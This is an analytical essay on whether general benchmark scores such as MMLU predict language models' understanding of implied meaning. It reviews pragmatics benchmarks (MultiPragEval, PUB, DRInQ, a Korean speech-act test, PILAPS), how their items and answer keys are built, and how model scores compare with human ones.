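Developers keep making language models larger and training them on more text, which improves their results on almost any test. A sample that mixes old small models with new large ones will therefore show high correlations between abilities that have little else in common. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability across a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is nearly useless for predicting reading ability within a single class.

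Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the agreement comes from this. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could predict. The drop is large, but the remaining correlation is still well above zero, so size doesn't explain all of the agreement. Size is also a crude stand-in for what developers do to improve a model, since two models of the same size may differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

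Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, controlled for release date instead. Across 19 models and five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA), a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. The corresponding figure in people is usually 40 to 60%. After Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, the component still accounted for 77%. So models that scored well for their release date on one of these benchmarks generally did so on the others.

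He also found that the agreement may be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the leading component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. The last figure is weak evidence by itself because it rests on only four models. But one would expect this decline if developers first improved everything at once by scaling up and then began to specialize.

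This matters for the correlation of 0.95 because nearly all the models behind it date from July 2023 to April 2024, roughly when Krakauer found that benchmarks agreed most closely. The models also range widely in ability, from Llama 2 7B, which scored 21.8% on implied meaning, to Claude 3 Opus, which scored 85.0%.

The proxy's success does not depend on the two weakest models. Without the two Llama 2 models, 36 pairs remain, of which 34 are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied, and tau is still 0.93. But the remaining models still range from a 7-billion-parameter model that fits on a good home computer to the best commercial model of its day. Excluding the commercial models as well would leave four models and six pairs, too few to support a conclusion.

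*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters so that they would be similar in size. Many correlations between benchmarks stayed high, such as 0.86 between MATH and GSM8K and 0.88 between a set of science questions and a reading test. An exception was SIQA, which covers everyday social situations, including why somebody did something or how they will feel afterwards. Although SIQA, HellaSwag and PIQA are all supposed to test common sense, SIQA's rank correlation was only 0.2 with HellaSwag, which is about how a described scene continues, and 0.06 with PIQA, which is about handling physical objects.

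SIQA tests reasoning about people's motives, which is part of working out what they mean, but it does not test implied meaning itself. If pragmatic competence behaves like the skill SIQA tests, other benchmark scores will predict it poorly among models of similar size. Another possibility is that SIQA's questions or answers are unreliable, since noise weakens a test's correlations with other tests. Ruling this out would require showing that SIQA scores correlate with scores on other tests of social reasoning.

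### The same order, but different distances

Tau would still be 0.95 if every model's score on MultiPragEval were cut in half. A high rank correlation therefore can't reveal how much implied meaning a model understands, or even how large the difference between two models is. For that one has to look at the scores:

| Model | MultiPragEval (English) | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 86.8 | 61.0 |
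| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66.4 | 79.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.7 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 50.3 | 61.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 35.0 | 66.0 | 24.3 |

Opus and GPT-4 differ by 0.4 points on MMLU and by almost 10 on implied meaning. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores would have called them equal. The pair still counts as concordant because tau depends only on which model scores higher on each test, not by how much.

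A straight line fitted to all 11 models uses MMLU scores to predict scores on implied meaning. It predicts about 51% for Gemma-7B, which is about 16 points too high, since the model scores 35%. It predicts about 74% for both GPT-4 and Opus, which is right for GPT-4 and 11 points too low for Opus.

Park and colleagues point out that MATH, unlike MMLU, reflects the gap between Opus and GPT-4, and take this as a hint that advanced mathematics and pragmatic inference share something. But Sonnet scores about 10 points higher than Haiku on implied meaning and slightly lower on MATH, so the two comparisons together show no pattern. The comparison with GPT-4 is also weakened by a mismatch in versions. The version tested on MultiPragEval was from April 2024, but several of the benchmark scores listed for it, including the one on MMLU, are those OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023.

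Misses like these become more likely when developers train models to do well on the proxy. For example, T3Q-ko-solar, a further tuned version of the open model Solar, had reached the top of a leaderboard for Korean language models. But Koo and colleagues found that it scored about 5 points lower than the original Solar on the Seoul group's Korean test of speech acts, which measures how well models recognize what speakers are doing.

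This is one pair of models, and a difference of 5 points may be partly luck. But comparing two models of the same origin and size is the strictest kind of test for a proxy, because general improvement from one generation to the next can't produce a correlation between their scores. These two models differ in their tuning, and the one with the better leaderboard position did not have the better pragmatic score. The many variants in Federiakin's sample differ from each other in the same way, which may be why following instructions had such a low loading there.

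### Does a pragmatics test measure pragmatics?

If a pragmatics test ranks models almost exactly as MMLU does, it may measure only general ability. Psychologists check for this with two requirements, which Kearns applies to language models.

Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability should agree. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. Discriminant validity means that they should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of different abilities. If MATH predicted scores on a geography quiz as well as it predicted scores on other mathematics tests, there would be no reason to speak of mathematical ability as something separate. For pragmatics, both requirements together come down to a comparison:

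correlation(pragmatics test A, pragmatics test B) > correlation(pragmatics test A, MMLU)

The published figures are the opposite of what we would expect if pragmatics tests measured a distinct ability. One of the Seoul group's pragmatics tests, MultiPragEval, appears to agree better with MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and virology, than two of the group's pragmatics tests agree with each other. MultiPragEval's correlation with MMLU is 0.95, while Koo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the group's speech act test and its implicature test. The lower figure is still clearly positive, as convergent validity requires. The choice of coefficient is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 0.95 is a Kendall's tau, which tends to be the smallest of the usual correlation coefficients.

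The comparison isn't fair, however, because the 0.67 comes from Korean tests and the 0.95 from English ones, with different sets of models. A set with a narrower range of ability would produce lower correlations throughout. A proper check would test the same models, preferably of similar size, on two pragmatics tests and two knowledge tests. Recognizing an implicature and recognizing an indirect request may also be partly different skills, in which case no proxy could stand in for all of pragmatic competence.

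MultiPragEval shows that understanding implied meaning is different from understanding literal meaning. Five of the 15 models got at least 95% on the English questions about literal meaning. Their scores on the questions about implied meaning ranged from 59% (Solar) to 85% (Claude 3 Opus), a 26-point difference that a test of literal meaning alone would not have shown.

Theory-of-mind scores should be a better proxy for pragmatic ability than vocabulary or grammar scores if understanding implied meaning depends on reasoning about other minds. In a comparison of 48 language models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatic tasks, and it predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on linguistic benchmarks did. Part of this correlation is probably due to model size, since larger models tend to do better on all three kinds of test. But size should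 raise linguistic scores too, and they were weaker predictors, which suggests that theory of mind and pragmatics have something more specific in common. The correlation does not establish that pragmatic understanding requires theory of mind, because at 0.68 some models could still handle implied meaning and fail at theory of mind.

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The models also played language games such as Taboo, in which one player must get another to guess a word without using certain obvious clues. Scores on an existing pragmatics test correlated with scores on both the question-answering benchmarks and the games. Theory of mind and emotional intelligence scores correlated better with the games.

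Momentè and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and eight models are too few for a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds up, it would fit the distinction between explaining what a character in a story meant and interacting with a partner. Answering a question about a story is much like answering other exam questions, so scores on those should predict it fairly well. In Taboo, the model has to keep track of what its partner has understood so far, and knowing more facts helps less with that. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, were almost equal on the question-answering benchmarks but played some of the games very differently.

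A new test may not correlate with existing benchmarks, even when those benchmarks share a strong general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated with their average scores on standard benchmarks at 0.86, but one test, which involves completing a grid of visual patterns, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. If standard benchmarks can miss the ability to see a pattern in a picture, they might miss other abilities too, and the only way to find out is to test for them.

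### Where in training the ability comes from

A correlation between two abilities is easier to trust if we know why it exists. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models at three successive stages of training. A model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text during pretraining, to imitate good answers to requests during supervised fine-tuning, and to produce the kind of answers people prefer during preference optimization. The test gave the models two plausible continuations of a conversation and asked what the speaker meant by each and why someone would choose one over the other.

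Even models that had only been pretrained were sensitive to such differences, and larger models trained on more text did better. The two later training stages improved performance further.

This helps explain both the high correlations and the exceptions. Pretraining is also where a model picks up most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so larger models trained on more text tend to be better both at answering questions about law or virology and at understanding hints. The later stages mainly change how a model uses what it has learned. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore have similar knowledge scores but different pragmatic ones, and tuning for a leaderboard can move the two scores in opposite directions, as may have happened with T3Q-ko-solar.

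### What a proxy can and cannot do

General benchmarks are good enough for a first cut when a company is choosing a customer assistant from a dozen models, ranging from small free ones to the most expensive. A model that is 20 points behind on MMLU will very probably be worse at understanding customers too, so testing it separately would waste money.

General scores are of little use for choosing between the last two or three candidates, because those models will have nearly the same scores. Opus and GPT-4 nearly tied on MMLU but differed by 10 points on implied meaning. MMLU is now saturated and no longer separates such models. Newer composite indices still do, but the correlation of 0.95 was for MMLU and 11 models that are now more than two years old, so it can't be assumed to hold for newer indices and models.

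The company also can't tell from a proxy ranking whether the top model is good enough. The best of a dozen models may still miss one complaint in seven, which is about how often Claude 3 Opus chose the wrong reading on MultiPragEval. Even that figure is hard to judge, because Park and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. It also concerns characters in stories, not an assistant's own user. Even when a test involves a user, an agent can be better at completing a task than at anticipating needs, or the reverse, so π-Bench scores the two separately.

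## Writing questions about implied meaning and fixing the right answers

Scores in law or arithmetic can't show whether a model understands hints well enough, so testing this directly requires separate questions. The writer has to choose which kinds of implied meaning to cover, the situation for each utterance, the wrong answers and which answer to count as right, then find people to compare the models with. Some of these choices can change a model's score by 20 points.

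### Which kinds of meaning to cover

In 2022 Sileo and colleagues proposed a pragmatics-centered framework for evaluating language models. In 2023 Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could work out implicatures and concluded that this depends on how developers fine-tune them. The same year Hu, Floyd and colleagues compared people with models on seven phenomena, which *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) lists as deceit, indirect speech, irony, maxims, metaphor, humor and coherence. Each of their questions about indirect speech described a short scene ending in an utterance, then offered four answers: the implied meaning, the literal meaning and two distractors. Later tests copied this format. Orsini and Brunato (2025) point out in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, which introduces an Italian test, that there were only 20 of these questions.

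Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) aimed for breadth in *PUB*, which has 14 tasks and about 28,000 items. They wrote some 6,100 of the items and adapted the rest from older datasets. Ten tasks concern implicature. The others cover presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted), words like "here" and "now" that depend on who is speaking, and expressions such as "the chisel" for a sculptor. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other has made dinner plans. The other replies, "I have reservations at the new French place." Llama 2 70B interpreted this as a conditional yes, while people took the restaurant as extra information.

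Using many tasks can show a model's weaknesses separately. Two of PUB's tasks use the same figurative comparisons. In one, the model has to say whether the second speaker agrees with the first, and in the other, whether a "yes" is sincere or sarcastic. People did equally well on both, but the larger models did about 13% worse on sarcasm, a difference that an average over the two tasks would have hidden.

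Orsini and Brunato object that the items about indirect answers give very little context, often a single question. This seriously limits a test of how context changes meaning. Tests with richer situations usually cover fewer phenomena, although *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark, covers several in more than one setting.

### Putting the same words in different situations

The Korean speech act test by Koo and colleagues is narrow and carefully built. All of its utterances are statements, and each statement appears twice. In one story it only informs, and in the other it also does the work of a directive, a commissive or an expressive:

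| Statement | Story in which it only informs | Story in which it does something else |
|---|---|---|
| "It's nice outside" | Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks her husband about the weather | Her husband has been lying on the couch all day, and she suggests going out |
| "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak" | A daughter asks what the family will eat | The daughter has said she would like beef, and her mother promises it |
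| "Cheolsu is a chef" | Somebody asks what Cheolsu does for a living | A guest has just tasted Cheolsu's cooking and praises it |

There are 40 such pairs for each of the three types, which makes 240 items. The pairing prevents a model from doing well through a fixed habit. A model that takes every statement literally scores 50%, because it gets all the direct items right and all the indirect ones wrong. A model that always looks for a hidden purpose also scores 50%. Since the statement is the same in both stories, its wording can't explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong.

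*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) extends the idea from two situations to several, using questions instead of statements. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is scolding her. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is in effect admitting that she hasn't done hers. Arai and Ren had GPT-4o write such situations for 300 everyday questions, each with at least five different purposes.

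The Italian test instead varies how conventional the indirectness is. "Can you drive?", like "Can you reach the salt?", is a stock way of making a request. But when Margherita can't find her phone and Fausto says "Did you hear the ring coming from the kitchen earlier?", she has to infer that the phone is in the kitchen, because his question isn't a stock way of saying so. The test has 40 scenes of this second kind and 30 pairs built on stock phrases, in which one scene favors the indirect reading and the other the literal one. Fausto's "Can you drive?" is a request if he is tired, but if Margherita has a headache, he may be asking whether she is able to.

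The distinction between stock phrases and other indirect remarks matters because a model can learn stock phrases the way it learns vocabulary. The small model Llama 3 8B rated the indirect reading of stock phrases at 4.9 out of 5 for plausibility, slightly higher than people did. When the remark was not a stock phrase, it rated the indirect reading at about 3.4 and the literal one at about 4.4, while people preferred the indirect reading. A test made up only of stock phrases would not have shown this difference between the model and people.

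The Korean test partly has this weakness. Most of its expressive items use idioms, such as calling food "honey flavored" to praise it or "dog food" to complain about it. Every model did best on expressive items, which may show only that the models know Korean idioms. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) grades its English and Korean utterances by how indirect they are, and gives the context in a picture instead of in text.

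Writing good contexts is difficult even for people. Arai and Ren asked people to invent a situation in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. In one person's version, a husband says it to his wife the day after she cooked a bad meal. He could be insulting her, but he might also be trying to console her. In GPT-4o's version, an adult child says it "mockingly" after seeing a parent's messy dining area. The adverb makes the insult clear, but it also removes most of what the reader was supposed to work out. Still, raters thought on average that the situations people wrote led to the intended meaning more reliably than GPT-4o's did.

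Translation adds another difficulty. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which introduces a Slovene benchmark, argues that machine-translated items are unsuitable for testing non-literal language. For MultiPragEval, Park and colleagues started with machine translations of Korean items, but then had Korean linguists adapt the names and settings and native speakers check the result. In the English version of the example they use most, Emily asks why there are so many oranges in Charlie's kitchen, and Charlie answers, "My uncle lives in Florida." The Chinese version has raisins and an uncle in Xinjiang. But in the German version, there is a lot of wine in the house, and the uncle *runs a winery* in Freiburg. That comes much closer to stating where the wine came from, so the German item is probably easier.

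### Wrong answers that identify the mistake

The options for Charlie's remark separate literal errors from other mistakes fairly well:

| Option, in short | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| The uncle sent the oranges | The model found the implied meaning |
| The uncle resides in Florida | A literal error |
| Floridians don't like oranges | The model looked for a hidden meaning and found a wrong one |
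| The uncle's house is in the country | The same, with even less support |
| None of the above | The model rejected the intended meaning |

Hardly anybody would choose the options about Floridians' tastes or the uncle's house. With five options, the chance level is 20%, but a model that can rule out those two and "none of the above" has a 50% chance of guessing right without any idea why Charlie mentioned his uncle. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes an item with the same problem. Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show was, and she says only that Alex sang a song. The intended meaning is that the performance was dull, and the literal option repeats her words. One of the other two options, that Betsy is in love with Alex, is also easy to rule out.

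In DRInQ, every wrong option is the right answer in some other situation. In one example, a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open, drafty window. The guest wants the window closed. Other options are that the host should put on a jacket, that the guest is offering to turn on the heater, and that the guest simply wants to know. The question could mean any of these, so choosing the right one requires knowledge of timid guests and open windows.

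Better distractors also reveal different mistakes. In DRInQ, models often read too much into a remark, although language models are better known for reading too literally. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" offers to carry some of a younger one's shopping. People understood this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish look, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a simple request, but the model chose an apology for having ignored the child's love of music. A test with only one non-literal option would have either counted both answers as correct or not offered them.

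MultiPragEval also checks for over-reading by including items where the right answer is "none of the above." In one, Emily asks how old Charlie's brother is, and Charlie says "He's 28." The options include that the brother is unemployed and that Charlie doesn't know his age, but not that the brother is 28. In English, scores on such items ranged from 13% for Llama 2 7B to 93% for Claude 3 Opus. A high score isn't always a good sign, because a model may choose "none of the above" too readily. Llama 2 13B may have done this, since it got 65% of these items right but only 27% of the questions about implied meaning as a whole.

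The Korean speech act test offers labels instead of paraphrases. For the wife's "It's nice outside," the right label is a suggestion, and "providing information" is always included as the opposite reading. In the other story, "providing information" is right and a suggestion is the opposite reading. The other two options are labels picked at random. This makes mistakenly literal readings easy to count, but a model can choose the right label without knowing *what* the wife is suggesting.

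### What the Korean test found

Koo and colleagues tested 12 models from late 2023 and early 2024, three times each, and gave the same questions to 52 people. These models are several generations behind the ones people use now, so their scores say little about current systems. The pattern in them is still instructive:

| | All items | Direct items | Indirect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.64 | 75.22 | 80.05 |
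| Claude 3 Opus | 71.94 | 69.17 | 74.72 |
| GPT-4 | 71.39 | 84.72 | 58.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 66.67 | 87.50 | 45.83 |
| Solar | 65.00 | 84.44 | 45.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.75 | 41.94 | 25.83 |

Claude 3 Opus was the only model that, like people, did better on indirect items than on direct ones. The other 11 models scored an average of 31.64 points lower on indirect items, and Claude 3 Haiku scored at chance on them.

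Opus and GPT-4 scored almost the same overall but made different mistakes. GPT-4 was much better than Opus at recognizing plain statements and much worse at noticing when a statement was meant as something else. Seven of the 12 models, including Mistral Medium, beat people on direct items. Mistral Medium probably did so because it takes statements literally by default, which is the right answer on half of the test, rather than because it understands plain Korean statements better than Koreans do.

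A stricter scoring rule would give credit only when a model gets both stories in a pair right. Koo and colleagues don't report this, but their figures set limits on it:

direct + indirect − 100 ≤ pairs fully right ≤ the lower of the two scores

For Mistral Medium, this gives between 33% and 46% of pairs, well below its overall score of 67%. The range is 44% to 69% for Opus and 55% to 75% for people.

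The paper contains errors that matter to anyone reusing its numbers. GPT-4's scores for directives, commissives and expressives (38.33, 45.83 and 57.5) are identical to Mistral Small's. They average 47.22, which is Mistral Small's score on indirect items, whereas GPT-4's is 58.06, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The abstract also gives Opus 65% on the version in which models answered in their own words, but the results table gives 90.37%.

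The third error is in the table that compares speech acts with implicature. It lists each of MultiPragEval's English scores under the wrong heading, so GPT-4's average of 75.28 appears as its score for the maxim of manner. The correlation of 0.67 between the two tests still seems sound, because recalculating it from MultiPragEval's Korean scores gives the same number.

### Who decides what the speaker meant

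In one Korean item, a restaurant employee tells customers waiting in line outside, "It's sold out." According to the answer key, the employee is suggesting that they go to another restaurant. All 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead.

Koo and colleagues take this as evidence that requests and suggestions are hard to recognize when they are phrased as factual statements. Judging by the arithmetic, it may instead be evidence that the answer key is wrong.

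If one in ten Koreans took the sentence to have the meaning marked correct in the answer key, the chance of finding no such person in a sample of 52 would be about 1 in 240.

Grice defined implicature as something the speaker means, which is another reason to doubt the answer key. The customers will probably go elsewhere once they hear that the food has run out, but that may be their own conclusion rather than something the speaker meant. In a similar item, somebody points at the air conditioner and says "It's too cold." 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized this as a request, since pointing would be useless if the speaker only wanted to describe the temperature.

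One could defend the key on the grounds that the staff member's only reason to speak was to save people a pointless wait. Perhaps everyone understood that and still preferred the other label because the sentence does provide information. But then the item has two right answers, which is no better than having a wrong one in the key. Correcting it would raise everyone's score on the 40 indirect directives by 2.5 points and leave the ranking unchanged. The larger worry is how many other items have the same problem. Koo and colleagues count nearly 63% of the directive items as stating facts.

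The Italian test shows how often a writer's intention can misfire. Orsini and Brunato didn't fix a single right answer. They had 21 native speakers rate how plausible each reading was, from 1 to 5, with seven people rating each scene:

| Type of scene | Indirect reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, context favors the indirect reading | 4.64 | 2.57 |
| Stock phrase, context favors the literal reading | 3.60 | 3.58 |
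| No stock phrase, indirect reading intended | 4.22 | 3.33 |

In the scenes written to favor the literal reading, people found both readings equally plausible. In one of these scenes, Fausto had been sure that Margherita wanted to make pizza, and he said, "Why don't we make pizza tonight?" The writers meant this as a question about why pizza was no longer possible, but raters gave that reading 1.29 and the ordinary suggestion 4.57. Raters preferred the literal reading to the intended one when Margherita asked whether they needed cash for a trip and Fausto answered, "I'll stop by tomorrow." They gave 3.14 to the intended reading, that the two do need cash, and 4.86 to the literal promise to go and get it.

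If the writers had declared their own readings correct, a model that agreed with Italians would have lost marks on both items. A similar mismatch may explain why Koreans scored lower on direct items than on indirect ones. Readers tend to look for a point in a story's remarks, even if the writer didn't intend one.

Some of MultiPragEval's answer keys look doubtful for the same reason. When a doctoral student talks at length about a theory, Charlie tells her, "You're the professor." The keyed answer is that she knows a lot but talks too much. In English, the remark could just as well mean that he defers to her expertise, which none of the options covers, so a careful reader might choose "none of the above." In another item, Emily says of a friend who hasn't turned up, "Either he comes or he doesn't." Claude 3 Opus matched the key by answering that she doesn't care, while GPT-4 was marked wrong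 for answering that he may or may not come. Without a human sample, nobody can tell how many English speakers would have given GPT-4's answer.

In PUB, people's agreement with the answer key varies widely between tasks. Sravanthi and colleagues had three people answer 100 items per task and measured agreement with the phi coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. People's agreement with the key was 0.94 on sarcasm but 0.35 on whether an assumption behind a conversation was valid. If both answers are equally common and people err equally in both directions, these figures correspond to matching the key about 97% and 68% of the time. On the assumption task, people agreed with Llama 2 70B almost as much (0.33) as with the key. A low model score on that task is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstands what people assume.

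An obvious remedy is to let readers decide the right answer. In DRInQ, Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same reading, which then became the right answer. That reading matched the one GPT-4o wrote the item to convey in 94% of the easier items but only 27% of the hard ones. If Arai and Ren had used GPT-4o's reading instead, most of the hard items would have had the wrong answer.

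This makes sense especially for constructed items because a character in a three-line story, unlike a real speaker, has no intentions beyond those readers can find in the text. A meaning that no reader finds is therefore hard to defend as the right one. But the rule also excludes remarks as open-ended as Grice's about the friend who hasn't been to prison yet, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognizes that a remark is ambiguous.

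### What a human score of 78% means

People averaged 77.64% on the Korean test, which could happen in two very different ways. If 78% of people choose the right answer on every item and the rest slip up, the majority is always right and the answer key is fine. But if everyone agrees with the key on 78% of the items and nobody does on the others, the average is the same and the key is wrong on more than 50 of the 240 items. A model that understood every story exactly as Koreans do would then score 78%.

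The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and only item-by-item results could show where. Koo and colleagues give counts for two items, one of which nobody got right. They also report that scores hardly differed by sex, age or field of study, which they take as a sign that the sample is representative. It could equally mean that the lost marks have more to do with the items than with the people. The labels may be part of the problem. People rarely confused direct and indirect readings compared with the models, so more of their errors fell on the randomly chosen labels. If the options happen to include both "recommending" and "suggesting," for instance, a person can understand the remark perfectly and still lose the mark.

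So the 5.7-point gap between people and Claude 3 Opus is hard to interpret. With 240 items, a model's score has a standard error of about three points, which makes the lead suggestive at best. A newer model that scored 90% would match the test writers' answers more often than ordinary Koreans do, but that wouldn't show superhuman understanding.

The way researchers choose items can also widen the gap between human and model scores. On DRInQ's 400 hard items, people averaged 88% and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. (The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's score on these items as 76%, but the results table gives 62%.) Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with people on them, which lowers the models' scores. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The human score apparently could not fall below 80%, because at least four of five annotators had to agree for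 an item to be included. The average would be 88% if one annotator dissented on 60% of the items and none dissented on the rest.

A gap also appears in newer data not based on invented stories. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) uses 4,735 items built from real Chinese online comments, with plausible misreadings as the wrong options. People got 90.8% right, and eight models averaged 68.7%. Models often identified a comment as ironic or playful but got the writer's purpose wrong. People validated these items too, so the human score may again be somewhat too high.

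The choice of people also matters. Koo and colleagues recruited from the general public and excluded anyone who had studied linguistics, but all their participants were between 20 and 30, and all but one were students or graduates. PUB's evaluators were graduates of a technical university. Nobody has checked whether older or less educated people would score differently on either test.

In a much-discussed study, *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?*, Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023) wrote 20 short dialogues, most of which break one of Grice's maxims. They asked people and models "How do you interpret this dialogue?" and graded the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.80, the best person 4.55, and a group of 71 mostly Serbian students 2.80.

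Park and colleagues objected that the participants were not native speakers of English, a reasonable explanation at the time. A later version of the study undermines it, because the 76 native speakers whom Bojić and colleagues added from the United States did even worse, averaging 2.34. That version appeared in a journal in June 2025, according to Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs*.

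The low human scores much more likely reflect how fully people wrote down what they had understood than how well they understood it. Adults who understood dialogue in their own language that badly would struggle to get through a day. In one of the paper's illustrations, a man invites a woman up to see his butterfly collection, and she replies "Sorry, I have a boyfriend." Few native speakers would miss that she is rejecting him. The participants didn't know that the study was about implied meaning, and the question let them comment on whatever they liked. Somebody who writes "she's turning him down" has understood the exchange, but GPT-4 will explain the invitation, the refusal and the politeness of both, in the same detail all 20 times. Multiple-choice questions remove this advantage because neither people nor models have to write an explanation.

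## How scores change with dialogue, language and prompt

A good score on short English stories would be more reassuring if it carried over to longer conversations, other languages and other ways of putting the question. *PILAPS*, which appeared in November 2026, varies all of these for the same eight models. It has 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, in three parts:

| Part | Questions per language | English source | Chinese version |
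|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 165 | PragMega, short stories that psychologists wrote to test people | Adapted from the English |
| Brief dialogue | 718 | LUDWIG, a collection of questions with indirect replies | Adapted from the English |
| Extended dialogue | 60 | The sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* | Separate questions from the sitcom *My Own Swordsman* |

The constructed part covers the seven phenomena that Hu, Floyd and colleagues tested in 2023, such as irony, metaphor and deceit. The brief part adds an eighth, implicature in answers to yes-or-no questions. One person asks, "Are you a morning person?", the other says, "I'm more of a night owl," and the model has to decide whether this means yes or no. The extended part covers only humor, irony and broken maxims, because models had trailed people most on these in 2023. In one dialogue, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom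 protests that he just arrived, and Mark answers, "Good, perfect timing," meaning that Tom can take him home.

Four of the models come from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3) and four from American ones (Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Llama models). The main results come from a prompt that asks directly for the answer. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to its lowest level, so it would not interfere with their comparison of prompts.

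### From invented stories to sitcom scripts

Humor, irony and maxims appear in both the constructed and the extended part, which makes a like-for-like comparison possible. These are the average scores on the three:

| | English, constructed | English, extended | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 87 | 96 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 71 | 85 | 82 |
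| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 51 | 75 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 41 | 54 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 39 | 58 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 41 | 50 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46 | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44 | 35 | 34 | 26 |
| People | not tested | 77 | not tested | 83 |

Every model did worse on extended dialogue than on constructed stories, in both languages. Gemini's averages show a similar drop in English, from 97.5% on all the constructed questions to 86.4% on all the dialogue, although the dialogue figure includes the yes-or-no questions.

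In their conclusions, the researchers stress this drop and the models' tendency to take remarks literally. They also note that most models scored below native speakers. They say much less about the best model, which beat the native-speaker average in five of six comparisons:

| Extended dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| English humor | 78 | 66 |
| English irony | 95 | 85 |
| English maxims | 87 | 79 |
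| Chinese humor | 85 | 67 |
| Chinese irony | 95 | 90 |
| Chinese maxims | 90 | 91 |

Each of these scores is based on 20 questions, so one question is worth five points. Gemini's lead on English irony is two questions, and its deficit on Chinese maxims is less than one. Over all 60 English questions, Gemini got 52 right and the average participant got 46. The participants were ten Cambridge students per language, who were told to go with their first, natural interpretation. The models answered with reasoning turned off, so both they and the students might have done better with more thought.

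The lead on humor is the largest and probably the least meaningful. The answer scored as correct is the punch line the scriptwriters chose. When Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend and asks what the bright side is, the correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." The line is funnier if you know the characters are comic-book fans, but the researchers had replaced their names with ordinary ones to keep models from identifying the show. A participant who preferred "At least you two never moved in together" would have misunderstood little, if anything. The scripts are also available online, so a model may have learned the line in training and chosen it despite the new names.

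It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from dialogue itself. The researchers did not test people on the constructed questions, so people's scores might fall by as much as Gemini's. PragMega has also been public for years, so its stories may have been in the models' training data.

An earlier Chinese test suggests that long dialogue isn't always an obstacle. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 dialogues from *My Own Swordsman*, averaging nearly seven turns each. In one, Wei complains that she had finally sneaked out of the house. When Xiaoguo picks up on "sneaked out," Wei claims she meant that she *skated* out, since the capital is covered in ice. The same Chinese character can mean either. The right answer is that she let something slip and is covering it up, and the literal option is that she skated.

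GPT-4 got 94% of these questions right in November 2023, about the same as ten undergraduates, who averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32. In *PILAPS*, Llama 3.3 70B scored 23% on questions from the same sitcom, about what guessing would give. Both the models and the questions differ. Yue and colleagues removed implicatures that depended on slang, added background in brackets and kept the characters' names, which may have helped GPT-4 recognize the scenes.

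Most of the other models they tested did badly. Text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, scored 24%, although it had scored more than 60% on Hu, Floyd and colleagues' English stories. Those two tests differ in both language and kind of text. *PILAPS* separates these factors by including stories and dialogue in each language, and the drop was about the same size in both.

The eight models in *PILAPS* do not include the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The constructed questions would be of little use for testing them anyway, since Gemini 3.5 Flash already scores close to the maximum on those questions.

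### Literal errors, in models and in people

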